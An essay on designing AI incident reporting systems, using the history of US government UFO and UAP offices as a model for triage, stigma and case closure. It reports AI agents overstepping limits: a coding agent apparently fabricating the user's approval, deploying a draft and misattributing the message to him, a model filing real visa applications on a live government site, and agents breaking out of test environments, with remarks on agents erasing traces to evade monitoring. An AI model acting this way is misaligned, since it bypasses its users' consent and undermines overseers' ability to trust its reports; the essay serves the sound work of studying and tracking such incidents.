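# Designing AI incident reporting systems: lessons from government programs that collect reports of anomalies

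## What a reporting system has to decide

An incident reporting system is a permanent process for collecting reports of things that went wrong, or nearly did, and working out what happened. Airlines, hospitals and drug regulators run them. US government offices have also collected reports of unexplained events for almost eighty years. They began with unidentified flying objects (UFOs), which the government now calls unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), and later added unexplained illnesses among officials, commonly called Havana syndrome and officially called anomalous health incidents (AHI). Most of the reports the UFO offices received were mistaken. Both the UFO and AHI offices had to handle secrets and depended on credible witnesses who had reasons to keep quiet.

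AI companies and their regulators now have similar work to do. Hoefer (2026) describes one of this year's cases in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. An Anthropic model was being tested on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The White House's AI task force has since put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for developers to report such events. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that existing laws cover a narrow set of events, and that companies decide how, when and what to report beyond those.

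Writers on AI incident reporting usually look to healthcare, transport and cybersecurity for models, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, did in 2024. Government UFO offices are a less obvious model. Sources on AI incidents and sources on UFO reports seldom mention each other, so most of the lessons for AI are inferred from the records.

### One report

In January 2026, a programmer described a session with Anthropic's coding agent in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026). Dwyer had asked the agent to run a local preview of an article and list the five worst typos. It found five, and the next message in the session was "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." Dwyer had not written that message. The agent published the draft with the typos, and when he asked what had happened, it said the message was his.

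Dwyer reported that an AI agent forged his permission and then lied about it. An office that received this report would first have to ask whether it is authentic. Dwyer supplied screenshots. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which searched posts on X for signs of AI deception, treats public links to a conversation as more reliable than screenshots, because a user can doctor a screenshot. Dwyer's account is more credible because he included details that reflect badly on him, such as having switched off the agent's permission checks. Better evidence came from people who did not know him. Young posted a session on the forum LessWrong in which a message approving a change appeared under the user's name, though the user had not typed it.

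The cause may also be mundane. In April, Dwyer (2026) proposed in *Claude mixes up who said what* that the harness, the software that passes messages to and from the model, was labelling some of the model's own messages as the user's. If so, the model did not lie, because the record it was given named Dwyer as the author. Readers then told him of similar behaviour in other companies' products, often in very long conversations, and he added a note doubting his explanation. Undated release notes from Anthropic list a change meant to stop the agent from acting on fabricated approvals. That fits a fault of this kind, though the notes do not mention his case.

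An office might try to reproduce a reported fault, but it should be careful about dismissing the report if the attempt fails. When users complained of forgetfulness and repetition in the same product, Anthropic engineers had trouble reproducing the problem because two unrelated experiments were masking it. Closing those reports as unreproducible would have meant dismissing a real bug.

Someone also has to decide who may see the material. Dwyer's agent could read the file that lists the servers he connects to, and a full transcript of such a session may expose a client's systems. The developer also holds records that outsiders don't have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) found that public incident databases lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that an investigator needs. Government offices face a harder version of this problem in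 classification, which here means only official secrecy.

Finally, the office has to respond to people who file reports. Dwyer hoped Anthropic would publish an analysis but expected that it would not, and he planned to use rival products more. Strangers told him to be more disciplined. At a hearing on the Pentagon's UAP office, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2024) argued that people who report need to know that someone will take their reports seriously and act on them in good faith.

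### Reports, incidents and causes

A *report* is one person's or machine's unchecked account of an event. An *incident* is the event itself, once someone has checked the reports and merged the duplicates. Dwyer's post is a report, the deployment he never asked for is the incident, and the cause could be a harness fault, a failure in long conversations or something closer to deception. An office can be sure that an incident happened without knowing its cause, which was roughly the situation in April.

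Details can change between the report and the catalogue. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list an incident that quotes the same invented message, so it is almost certainly Dwyer's. In their summary, which a language model helped to produce, the agent deletes files during the deployment. Dwyer's post describes the deletion of a backup file as a separate mishap on another occasion. Unless the story was different in the post they collected from X, their summary combines two events. They also included a case only if a mundane explanation seemed less plausible than deception or disobedience, and they stopped collecting in March, before Dwyer published the mundane explanation.

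Public databases can guard against some of this by numbering reports and incidents separately. The AI Incident Database, for instance, lists news report 7977 under incident 1697. The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which has investigated UAP reports for the Pentagon since 2022, merges reports of the same event into a single incident. But the glossary in AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* defines a "UAP incident" as any anomalous detection that an observer reports or a sensor records, which is a report in the sense used here.

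Merging reports is harder for software failures than for sightings of lights in the sky. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) raise but do not answer the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Dwyer's typos, a second session in which the agent answered its own question about flights, and the cases that other users posted may all have the same cause. Counting them as one incident would hide how often the fault occurs, so it seems safer to count each separately and link them to the common cause.

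A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Dwyer's case is close to a pure example. The agent corrected the typos and redeployed, so he saw no real harm done, but it scared him that the agent was giving itself commands to use potentially destructive skills. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, while legal definitions differ on whether to include them. Aviation settled this question long ago. Its international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes.

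### Closing a case

*Triage* is the first sorting of reports into those to investigate now, those to keep and those to close. The label an office puts on a closed file matters because later readers will treat it as a finding.

A case is *resolved* when evidence specific to it identifies the cause. AARO resolves many sightings by modelling satellites in three dimensions and checking whether the reported light matches sunlight glinting off one of them. A case is *unresolved for lack of data* when there is too little evidence to identify the cause. Of the 319 reports that AARO received in the year to May 2025, it resolved 114 and archived 191, which it can reopen if more data turns up. Archiving a report doesn't imply that its cause was extraordinary, or that it was something ordinary such as a balloon.

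*Debunking* is a policy of explaining reports away to lower public interest. A debunker's explanation may well be true, but it lacks evidence from the case. Suppose a company answered every report like Dwyer's with "language models make things up" or "you gave it too much access". Both statements are fair as generalities, but they don't explain where the message came from.

### How many flagged reports are real

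Dismissing reports unread is tempting largely because it produces few errors when real incidents are rare. If one report in 200 describes a real incident, a clerk who dismisses every report will be right 99.5% of the time but will miss all the real incidents.

Let *p* be the base rate, the share of all incoming reports that describe a real event of the kind sought. Let *s* be the share of real cases that triage flags, and *f* the share of the other reports that it flags by mistake. Then *ps* of all reports are real and flagged, and (1 − *p*)*f* are flagged in error. The predictive value, the share of flagged reports that turn out to be real, is

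$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Of 10,000 reports with *p* = 0.5%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 5%, 50 are real, and triage flags 45 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498. Investigators therefore open about 543 files, of which 8.3% are real, or about eleven false alarms for every real report. The roughly 9,460 dismissed reports include 5 real ones, about one in 1,900, which only an audit would find.

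That is a fairly good triage system. Catching all 50 real cases would raise the predictive value only to 9.1%, whereas cutting *f* from 5% to 1% would raise it to 31%. So evidence that quickly clears false reports (a session log, a flight path, a satellite's position) does far more to reduce the investigators' workload than getting better at spotting real cases. But a stricter filter usually lowers *s* as well, so more real cases end up among the reports nobody reads.

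The values of *s* and *f* are illustrative, but the base rate is loosely drawn from real data. Shaffer Shane and colleagues started with 183,420 posts that had passed a first screening, and 895 of them (0.49%) scored high enough to count as credible. A language model did the scoring and nobody verified most of the events, so this share is only a proxy for the base rate and may be far from the true value. The share also rose from about 0.2% in the first month to 0.6% in the last. With *s* and *f* fixed, that rise alone would increase the predictive value from 3.5% to 9.8%, and a manager might mistakenly credit the staff for the improvement.

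The base rate also depends on what the office is looking for. A harness bug is a false alarm to someone looking for deception but a true positive to someone responsible for the product's safety. Similarly, a drone over a military base worries the base commander, even though a UFO enthusiast would consider it a false alarm.

### Who stays silent

The formula takes the incoming reports as given, but people decide whether to send them. *Stigma* is the loss of standing, career or credibility that a person expects from making a report. *Addressing the Unknown* (Burstein, Jaeger and colleagues, 2025), an opinion paper from a committee of US aerospace specialists, explains that medical examiners can withdraw a pilot's certificate over a history of hallucinations, so a pilot who reports something very odd may fear losing it. In 1986 a Japan Air Lines cargo captain reported "two small ships and a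 mother ship" ahead of his aircraft, and he ended up in an office job for an extended period. He had also talked to the press, so the report alone may not explain the move, and the paper calls much of its evidence anecdotal. The US government's assessment, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Why does stigma still soar with UFOs?*, also includes accounts by aviators and intelligence analysts of "disparagement".

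Stigma lowers the number of reports, and it can also change the mix of people who report, which may matter more. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2,000 of the 10,000 reports above come from professionals and include 40 real cases, while the other 8,000 include 10. If three-quarters of the professionals stop reporting because they fear for their careers, the total falls by only 15%, to 8,500, but the real cases fall by 60%, from 50 to 20, and the predictive value drops from 8.3% to 4.1%. To the office, the subject would seem less worth investigating than before. The predictive value could instead rise if embarrassment mostly deterred people with weak evidence, so an office needs to know who has stopped reporting as well as how many.

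*Pilots Reporting UFOs* (2019) traces the stigma to people hearing "I saw something I could not identify" as "I saw an alien spacecraft". Reports of AI deception can be misheard in a similar way, with "the agent told me something false about its own actions" taken as a claim that the AI is malicious. Confidentiality also reduces reporting by professionals. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect that many developers cannot share transcripts from work, which leaves a sample tilted towards dramatic behaviour and people who like to post. For such reasons Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn against reading raw counts as a measure of danger. A count depends on people's willingness to report, how widely they use AI and how often that use does harm.

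### Does the comparison hold?

An obvious objection is that an AI incident office has little to learn from UFO offices, which have confirmed nothing extraordinary. AARO resolved 370 cases in its latest reporting year and attributed every one to something ordinary. AI incidents, by contrast, are known to occur. This year AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems. AI incidents also tend to leave records. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an independent evaluator, covers 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In none did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. A further objection is that the association with UFOs could attach some of their stigma to AI reports.

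Much of this is right, but it addresses whether the claims are true, and an office can mishandle true and false reports alike. It can close a file without evidence, keep a record secret longer than necessary, or discourage witnesses from coming forward, and logs do not prevent any of this. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after an OpenAI security test compromised another company's systems in the summer of 2026, developers found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but the public learned of this year's cases from outside researchers, government testers, and disclosures by AI firms and the companies their agents had breached, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

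METR's 44 cases also include only incidents that somebody caught. An agent that had erased its traces would be less likely to appear among them, and METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Automated monitoring has gaps even for ordinary faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. In Dwyer's case, the dispute was over whether the system's log recorded the right author.

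The objection still holds in at least two respects. Nobody can estimate *s* for a UFO office, because no extraordinary case has been confirmed. The office's history can show how an office loses witnesses or closes files badly, but not whether a triage rule catches rare, real events. An AI office can test its triage rule by adding known incidents to its queue and counting how many it flags.

An office can also reasonably demand more evidence about an AI incident than about a pilot's sighting. A sighting is over in minutes, and if no good sensor was pointing that way, the data never existed. AARO's 60% unresolved rate may be close to the best it could do. An AI developer can often pull the logs and run the session again. If 60% of its cases stayed unresolved for lack of data, the more likely explanation would be that somebody had failed to keep the records or had declined to hand them over.

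## The US Air Force's UFO files and the policy of debunking, 1947 to 1969

The US Air Force ran the longest of the government's UFO inquiries, from 1947 to 1969. By its final count, it received 12,618 reports and left 701 unidentified. The people labelling the files changed their attitude several times over those 22 years, though the evidence changed little. Most files held a witness's description of something brief and distant.

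### From Sign to Blue Book

In June 1947 Kenneth Arnold, a private pilot, reported nine objects flying very fast near Mount Rainier, and newspapers shortened his description to "flying saucers". More reports followed, and different parts of the military explained them as natural events, misidentified aircraft, new designs or spaceships. Quintanilla, who ran the Air Force's UFO program in its last years, writes in *The Investigation of UFO's* that the Air Force's Chief of Staff ended this confusion in December 1947 by ordering a single project, code-named Sign.

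Sign's staff evaluated 243 reports and considered both Soviet weapons and "extra-planetary" craft. In February 1949 they concluded that no evidence could prove or disprove that the objects were real aircraft of an unknown kind. They added that in wartime "rapid and convincing solutions" would be necessary to maintain morale. An explanation could serve that purpose without being correct, so the Air Force already had one motive for debunking. AARO's 2024 history of the government's UFO programs also repeats a story, from a single source, that Sign's staff had sent their superiors an estimate calling the objects interplanetary and that the Chief of Staff rejected it for lack of proof.

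Project Grudge replaced Sign that month and evaluated 244 reports, about the same number as Sign. Some accounts cited by AARO claim that the Pentagon had removed staff who favoured interplanetary explanations and that it wanted every report explained away. Those claims are hard to check, but the policy that followed is better documented. Grudge's staff recommended shrinking the project because its existence fed "war hysteria". The Air Force then ran a publicity campaign to persuade people that UFOs were nothing unusual. The campaign counts as debunking because its stated purpose was to calm the public.

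Captain Edward Ruppelt took over a revived Grudge in October 1951 and tried to correct this. By his own account, he fired three people after warning staff not to be "too pro or too con" about visitors from space. He also let analysts file a case as "unknown" instead of forcing an answer. The project became Blue Book in March 1952. An AI office would also need an "unknown" category, because an analyst who cannot tell a software fault from deception would otherwise have to pick one.

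### The Robertson Panel's argument

The Air Force counted 1,501 reports for 1952, compared with 843 for the previous five years combined. Sightings over Washington, D.C., that July were widely publicised. The CIA responded by convening a panel of five scientists in January 1953, chaired by the physicist H. P. Robertson. Durant (1953) wrote up their four days of discussion in *Report of Meetings of the Office of Scientific Intelligence Scientific Advisory Panel*. The panel reviewed eight cases in detail and about 15 more briefly.

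Their signed conclusions, in the CIA's *Report of Scientific Panel* (1953), make an argument in four steps:

1. No case pointed to foreign craft capable of hostile acts, and none called for a change in accepted science.
2. The emphasis on reporting UFOs was itself dangerous. Irrelevant reports clogged communication channels, and constant false alarms could lead defenders to ignore real signs of an attack.
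3. It also fed a "morbid national psychology", which an enemy could exploit with propaganda to cause hysteria and distrust of the authorities.
4. Security agencies should therefore strip UFOs of their special status and "aura of mystery", and should prepare both their staff and the public to recognise real threats.

Durant recorded the discussion behind the fourth step. The panel wanted an educational program with two aims, training and "debunking". Training would teach people, from enlisted men to researchers, to recognise balloons, meteors, mirages and aircraft reflections, by eye and on radar. Debunking would reduce public interest through television, films and articles about cases that had seemed puzzling until somebody explained them. The panel compared this to a conjuring trick, which loses its appeal once people know the secret.

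A fuller copy of Durant's account survives in a government file with letters by Peterson and Drain (1953). In it, the panel suggested hiring psychologists, an advertising expert and perhaps Walt Disney's company. It expected the program to take at least 18 months to two years, after which a small Air Force unit would follow up the few cases that might involve enemy equipment. Panel members also wanted someone to watch civilian UFO groups, because the groups could influence the public and might be used for subversion. Val Peterson, head of the civil defence agency, wrote back that the recommendations on public education were of considerable interest and proposed a meeting.

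### Testing the premises

The first premise was reasonable for the cases the panel examined, which the Air Force had picked from its best-documented files. But the panel also supposed that other cases would have similar explanations if more data were available, and it put the burden of proof on "the sighter, not the explainer". Although that rule is sensible for accepting a scientific discovery, it works poorly for a warning system because someone who glimpses a real intruder usually cannot document it. Getting the missing evidence is the investigator's job.

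The panel's treatment of one film shows the difference. Navy analysts had spent about 1,000 hours on footage from Tremonton, Utah, and concluded that the objects were not birds, balloons or aircraft. The panel found flaws in their work, such as measuring brightness on a copy of the film. After watching a short film of seagulls in bright sunlight, it thought the objects were probably birds. Panel members listed tests that could settle the question, including photographing balloons near the site, but did not run them. The case was therefore still unresolved, though the objects may well have been birds.

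The worry about overload was also reasonable, though the panel had little evidence that it was happening. Durant gives 1,900 reports for 1952, which is more than the Air Force's later count but only about five a day. Reports peaked above that average, and an attack during a peak would have come at the worst time. But the panel cited no case in which UFO reports had delayed a warning, and it asked for experts to study the problem. The file with Peterson's letter also holds a November 1952 memo by Alfred Maxwell, an Air Force general. He had asked the Air Staff about unexplained radar tracks and found no undue concern, because the radars' difficulty in identifying ordinary aircraft caused much more confusion. His answer was interim and covered only radar, but it suggests that UFOs were a small part of the confusion.

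The panel had no direct evidence for the third premise. It took the absence of UFOs from Russian propaganda as a possible sign of official policy. According to AARO, a CIA study group had already interpreted their absence from the Soviet press in much the same way. Soviet stories about saucers would presumably have counted as evidence for the premise too, so it is hard to see what could have counted against it. The underlying mechanism is still plausible, because anyone who can easily produce false reports can waste the time of an office that has to check them.

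The remedy was also based on the assumption that publicity generates reports. Ruppelt's staff had noticed some correlation between press stories and sightings, and an Air Force chart of summer 1952, reproduced in DocsTeach's *Appendix I Project Blue Book Report Number 8*, sets magazine coverage beside well-known sightings. But sightings could also lead to coverage, since a dramatic sighting produces articles as well as further reports. Publicity may also prompt people to report real events they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

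Even if every premise were true, training and debunking would affect the queue differently. In the earlier example of 10,000 reports, 50 of them real, investigators open about 543 files and find 45 real cases, a predictive value of 8.3%. If training prevents half the mistaken reports, they open about 294 files and still find 45 real cases, which raises the predictive value to 15.3%. If debunking instead halves real and mistaken reports alike, they open about 271 files and find only 22 or 23 real cases, and the predictive value stays at 8.3%. It would fall if ridicule deterred careful witnesses more than careless ones.

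The panel saw part of this danger. According to Durant's account, it warned that the ability to detect hostile activity would suffer if false reports saturated the channels or if UFOs "become discredited" in a reaction to the saucer scare. Debunking risked discrediting them in this way.

Other remedies came up at the same meetings. General William Garland, who ran the Air Force's technical intelligence centre, wanted more field investigation by well-briefed officers, a vigorous effort to declassify reports and a larger staff. Thornton Page, an astronomer on the panel, wanted better screening close to where sightings occurred. These measures would have addressed the overload without making witnesses look foolish.

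It is unclear how much of the media program was carried out. Quintanilla names one result, an Air Force office to answer the public's questions. Reports fell to 509 in 1953, but some drop was likely after a year as unusual as 1952. They passed 1,000 again in 1957 and 1966.

### What bases and pilots could disclose

The reporting rules that followed were in some ways better than the panel's media plan. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Regulation AFR200-2* (1954) required every base to report sightings promptly on a standard form. Witnesses had to compare the object's size with something held at arm's length, from the head of a pin to a basketball. Officers added the weather, nearby air traffic and their preliminary view of the cause. Air Defense Command then investigated in the field, and the technical intelligence centre analysed what the Command could not identify, an arrangement close to Garland's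 suggestion.

The problem was paragraph 9, which limited what a base could tell the public. According to Lynceans, a site that summarises the regulation, a base could answer local inquiries once it had positively identified the object as something familiar. If the object was "not explainable", the base could disclose only that the intelligence centre would analyse the data. Only headquarters released summaries of evaluated data.

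The rule had a sensible purpose, since a local officer's guess about an open case could mislead people. But it also biased what the public heard. The Air Force identified 74% of the 854 reports it evaluated from 1953 and 1954. If the rule had applied to all of them, bases could have explained about 632 cases and discussed none of the other 222. Someone who followed the subject in the local paper would have concluded that the Air Force solved every case it finished. The national summaries could correct this only for people who read them. When an unsolved case did become public, the earlier silence could look like concealment.

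An AI developer would create the same bias if it published analyses only of incidents whose cause it had found. It could avoid most of this bias by also listing open cases, giving the date, the kind of system and the evidence still missing, without speculating about the cause.

Airline pilots and ships' crews came under a separate instruction, *JANAP 146*, which the US and Canadian forces used for urgent intelligence sightings. Reportable sightings included missiles, submarines, unidentified flying objects and aircraft that appeared to be heading for North America. Anyone who disclosed such a report without authority could face prosecution under US espionage law or Canada's Official Secrets Act.

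Secrecy is easier to defend for the manual's own example, six jet bombers flying towards the east coast, than for every odd light. Pilots could not break the law by disclosing a report they had never filed, so the threat gave people who already feared ridicule another reason to stay silent. Two features of the manual are worth copying. A crew could cancel its report after identifying the object, as the crew in the example does when the bombers turn out to be American. Evaluators also graded how likely a sighting was to be a threat, from "positive" to "no threat", and they could do this before anyone knew the cause.

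Internally, the Air Force took UFOs more seriously than its public statements suggested. A press clipping from about 1960, *Air Force Says Unidentified Flying Objects Are 'Serious'*, quotes a notice from the inspector general that called identifying UFOs "serious" business and said the press sometimes treated them lightly. The Air Force's latest public statement had stressed that nobody had found even a fragment of a saucer. The two messages are compatible, but a witness who heard only the public one had less reason to report a sighting.

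### The Battelle study

In December 1951 the Air Force commissioned a statistical study of its files from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation in Ohio. The Air Technical Intelligence Center published the results under its own name as *Project Blue Book Special Report No. 14* (1955). Analysts coded 3,201 cases up to the end of 1952 onto punched cards, judged what each witness had probably seen and graded the quality of each report. They then used chi-square tests to check whether identified and unknown cases differed in colour, number, shape, duration, speed and brightness by more than chance would explain.

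The quality grades caused the longest argument. NOUFORS's *UFO studies research papers & books*, a page by UFO advocates, reproduces the counts for unknowns and for cases with insufficient information. Subtracting both from the study's total of 3,201 cases gives the number identified.

| Quality of report | Reports | Identified | Insufficient information | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 308 | 188 (61.0%) | 12 (3.9%) | 108 (35.1%) |
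| Good | 1,070 | 755 (70.6%) | 33 (3.1%) | 282 (26.4%) |
| Doubtful | 1,298 | 945 (72.8%) | 150 (11.6%) | 203 (15.6%) |
| Poor | 525 | 326 (62.1%) | 103 (19.6%) | 96 (18.3%) |
| All | 3,201 | 2,214 (69.2%) | 298 (9.3%) | 689 (21.5%) |

The share of unknowns was almost twice as high among excellent reports as among poor ones, whereas one would expect the opposite if unknowns were just ordinary objects badly described. NOUFORS treats this as a sign that the unknowns were something different. The sceptical article *Projekt Bluebook Sonderbericht Nr. 14* replies that the grades were the analysts' own judgements and that more information does not always help to identify an object.

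The finding is less dramatic given that analysts identified nearly the same share of excellent reports (61%) as poor ones (62%). Most of the gap between the two grades comes from how analysts labeled the cases they could not identify. They could say that a poor report was missing information, which they usually could not say of an excellent one.

Even so, the puzzle remains, because better reports ought to be easier to identify and the excellent ones were not. One possible reason is that skilled observers recognise Venus or a balloon and never report it, so the reports they do send are harder to identify than average. Another is that a vague description is easy to match to something ordinary, so some of the poor reports counted as identified may have been misidentified. The counts can't distinguish these explanations from the advocates'. A better test would have been to release balloons and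 count how often analysts labelled the resulting reports "unknown".

The chi-square results have a similar weakness. NOUFORS claims they put the chance that the unknowns were just familiar objects that analysts had failed to identify below 1%. But analysts labelled a case unknown because its description did not fit familiar objects, so the descriptions of knowns and unknowns were bound to differ. That difference is not evidence of a new kind of craft. The analysts also tried to build a model of a typical flying saucer from the unknowns and failed.

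The authors concluded that it was "highly improbable" that the reports described technology beyond current science. According to The Black Vault, a site devoted to declassified records, some researchers criticised this conclusion. The conclusion is defensible given the lack of physical evidence. The authors' further belief that fuller data would have explained every case is weaker, because they could not test it.

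The summary was also selective. It gave the share of unknowns as 9% for 1953 and 1954 and 3% for early 1955, but gave no share for the 3,201 cases the study analysed. The 3% was about four of 131 reports. The summary attributed the fall to faster investigation by trained officers. The share with insufficient information also fell, from 17% to 7%, as one would expect if investigators were gathering better evidence, but a greater readiness to accept ordinary explanations could have produced the same figures.

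### What "unidentified" meant

In the mid-1960s Blue Book had a staff of one officer, two sergeants and a stenographer. The base nearest a sighting made the first inquiries, and outside bodies such as the Weather Bureau and Kodak helped with the analysis. Quintanilla explains that a case was classed as "insufficient data" if it lacked something essential, such as the time or the object's position in the sky. A case counted as unidentified only if the report seemed to have all the information needed to suggest an explanation but the description matched no known object or phenomenon. This was stricter than "unexplained" in the ordinary sense, and it did not imply that the object was a spacecraft.

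In 1964 the office handled 562 reports, of which 99 had insufficient data and 19 were unidentified. Quintanilla's best example of an unidentified case came from Socorro, New Mexico, where the police officer Lonnie Zamora saw a shiny oval object take off with a roar and a blue flame. Investigators checked balloon releases, helicopters and missile tests, wrote to companies developing lunar vehicles and had the soil analysed. The nearest radar had shut down for the day less than two hours before the sighting. The investigators found no explanation and left the case open, but noted that nothing indicated an extraterrestrial origin.

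The final figures dropped this distinction. The Air Force's table, reprinted in the U.S. Navy's *UFO Fact Sheet* (1999), gives 12,618 reports and 701 unidentified, or 5.6%, and the yearly figures add up to both totals. According to the text beneath it, investigators had found causes for the other 11,917. Quintanilla's figures for 1964 contradict that. The table has the same 562 reports and 19 unidentified for that year, so the 11,917 must include his 99 cases with insufficient data.

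Some of the cases counted as explained were also uncertain. To check a suspected satellite, the office compared the report with the schedules of only two kinds, Echo and Pegasus, although more than 30 satellites were visible to the naked eye. If neither matched but the light behaved like a satellite, the office recorded a "probable or possible satellite". Satellites were the largest category in 1964, with 142 cases. Most of these answers were probably right, because satellites are common and the descriptions fitted. But cases closed only because the light resembled a satellite were not resolved, and a later reader cannot tell from the totals how many there were.

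The unidentified cases were also unevenly spread over time, with 303 of the 701 coming from 1952 alone. The Air Force left 14.4% of reports unidentified up to 1954, but only 2.4% from 1955 onwards. Better investigation probably explains some of this drop, but looser standards for closing a case might also have contributed. To tell the two apart, someone would have to regrade a sample of old files without seeing the original labels.

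Official counts do not always agree either. The final table shows 393 unidentified reports up to the end of 1952, while Battelle's analysts counted 689 unknowns for the same period. They worked from a larger set of cases, and their study tabulated "all sightings" separately from "object sightings", so their figure may include several accounts of one event. An office that wants its totals comparable over decades has to publish its rules for merging reports with them.

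### The Condon study

In March 1966 a committee of the Air Force's scientific advisers reported on Blue Book and recommended that a leading university study UFOs. The University of Colorado accepted the contract, worth $325,000 according to AARO, and the physicist Edward Condon directed the work from October 1966. Randle (2024), a UFO researcher, argues that the Air Force mainly wanted an excuse to close Blue Book and cites documents showing that officials had tried to end it for years. Such a motive would be a reason to look closely at how the university reached its findings, though it would not make them wrong.

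The study's methods were better than Blue Book's. Three field teams, usually pairing a physical scientist with a psychologist, tried to reach a site quickly after a sighting. Outside specialists examined photographs and radar anomalies. The report, which came out in November 1968, describes 59 cases in detail, ten of them from before the project. Condon concluded that 21 years of studying UFOs had added nothing to scientific knowledge and that further extensive study probably could not be justified.

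He estimated that about 90% of all UFO reports had plausible ordinary explanations. A subcommittee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, reviewing the report in 1970, found that about 30% of the cases his own staff examined were unexplained, and argued that so high a share was a reason to continue investigating. Investigators had chosen cases that looked promising, so a higher unexplained share was to be expected, and the two percentages are not interchangeable. The photographic cases were even less settled, with 19 of 35 lacking a firm answer. Twelve of those 19 lacked enough data, and seven were only "possible" fabrications. Of the other 16, analysts judged nine to be probable fabrications and seven to show natural or man-made things.

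A memorandum did the most damage to the project's reputation. In August 1966, before the university took the contract, an administrator named Robert Low suggested to colleagues that "the trick" would be to make the study look totally objective to the public while scientists saw a group of nonbelievers with almost no expectation of finding a saucer. Low then became the project's coordinator. Two staff members passed the memo to an outside critic, Condon fired them, and *Look* magazine published the story in 1968. Witnesses and critics now had written evidence that a senior member of the project had expected a negative result before it began. The memo does not show that anyone falsified a case, and Low may have been reassuring academics who feared for the university's name.

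A National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed the report between November 1968 and January 1969. It unanimously called the study "a very creditable effort", agreed that UFO research deserved no high priority, and found extraterrestrial visitors the least likely explanation for sightings. It also accepted that some sightings had no firm explanation. The panel gave the report's reasoning a serious endorsement, but its task was to assess the study as the report presented it. It did not investigate cases or hold hearings for the critics, so its approval could not settle the dispute over the memo. The Air Force cited the report and the panel's review when it closed Blue Book in December 1969.

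### Hynek's change of mind

J. Allen Hynek, an astronomer, was the program's scientific consultant for almost all of this time. Quintanilla credits him with keeping continuity as the officers changed. Hynek began as a sceptic whose main job was to recognise stars, planets and meteors in the reports. He suggested at the Robertson Panel's meetings, according to the copy in Peterson and Drain's file, that amateur astronomers might help "to spread the gospel" of the educational program.

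In March 1966 J. Allen Hynek offered marsh gas as a possible cause of some sightings in Michigan. The explanation drew national ridicule, and many people took it as an example of the Air Force explaining sightings away. By the end of the decade he was publicly criticising the Condon report. He spent the 1970s arguing that a minority of cases deserved scientific study, and in 1973 he founded a private centre to study them.

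His change of mind does not prove that those cases were extraordinary. He read the same descriptions as colleagues who remained unconvinced, and years of exposure to strange stories can mislead an expert as well as inform one. But he knew the files better than almost anyone, so the public took his criticism of how the Air Force had handled them seriously. Blue Book put each case into one of seven categories, and a single label does not record whether an expert disagreed. An AI office could record such disagreements in the case file, which would also help later reviewers decide which cases to examine first.

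## How the Pentagon's present office sorts its reports

Unlike Blue Book's final table, AARO's figures keep cases that lack data apart from the explained ones, in what it calls the active archive.

Most of AARO's reports come from the armed forces or civilian pilots. Military units report through their chain of command, and a 2023 order gave them 96 hours to do so. Pilots tell air traffic control, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forwards their reports every week. The latest figures, which AARO released in July 2026, cover the year to May 2025. AARO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* covers the 13 months before that.

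| Outcome | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 49 (6.5%) | 114 (35.7%) |
| Awaiting closure | 243 (32.1%) | 3 (0.9%) |
| Sent for further analysis | 21 (2.8%) | 9 (2.8%) |
| Active archive | 444 (58.7%) | 191 (59.9%) |
| Merged with another report | none listed | 2 (0.6%) |
| All | 757 | 319 |

Analysts had already concluded that the three cases awaiting closure in 2025 were satellite flaring (sunlight glinting off a satellite), but the director had not yet approved the finding. The office sent the nine cases that needed further analysis to intelligence agencies and scientific partners.

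The split between "resolved" and "awaiting closure" depends on when the cases are counted. The summary of the 2024 report lists 118 cases as resolved and 174 as queued for closure, while the main text gives the 49 and 243 in the table. Both pairs add up to 292, so the number of cases with an explanation is more reliable than the number AARO had formally closed.

### Why most reports go to the archive

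AARO archives a report when there is too little data to tell whether the object did anything unusual. In military video, the distance to the object is often missing. *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video* (Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2026) explains that without the distance, a bird near the aircraft can look like a large object far away. The aircraft's motion can also make a slow object seem fast, an effect called parallax. AARO could work out the speed of the object in the Navy's "Go Fast" video because the display showed the camera's angles and the range. The object was at about 13,000 feet and drifting at roughly wind speed, although it appeared to skim the sea.

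A report with less data can be easier to resolve. Civilian pilots' reports usually contain less data than military ones, but AARO concluded with high confidence that satellite flaring explained all 42 of the pilots' reports it had filed under "space". It archived 42 of the 57 reports from US forces in the Middle East in fiscal 2024. A time, a place and a direction can be enough to identify a satellite, but a minute of video may not be enough to tell a balloon from a drone if the distance is unknown. An office therefore needs to know which explanations it wants to test before it can judge whether a report has enough data.

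A shortage of analysts could also explain why many reports are archived. But if that were the main cause, the archived share would probably have fallen when the number of reports more than halved, and it did not. This supports AARO's view that its main shortage is of timely sensor data, although the mix of reports also changed between the two years.

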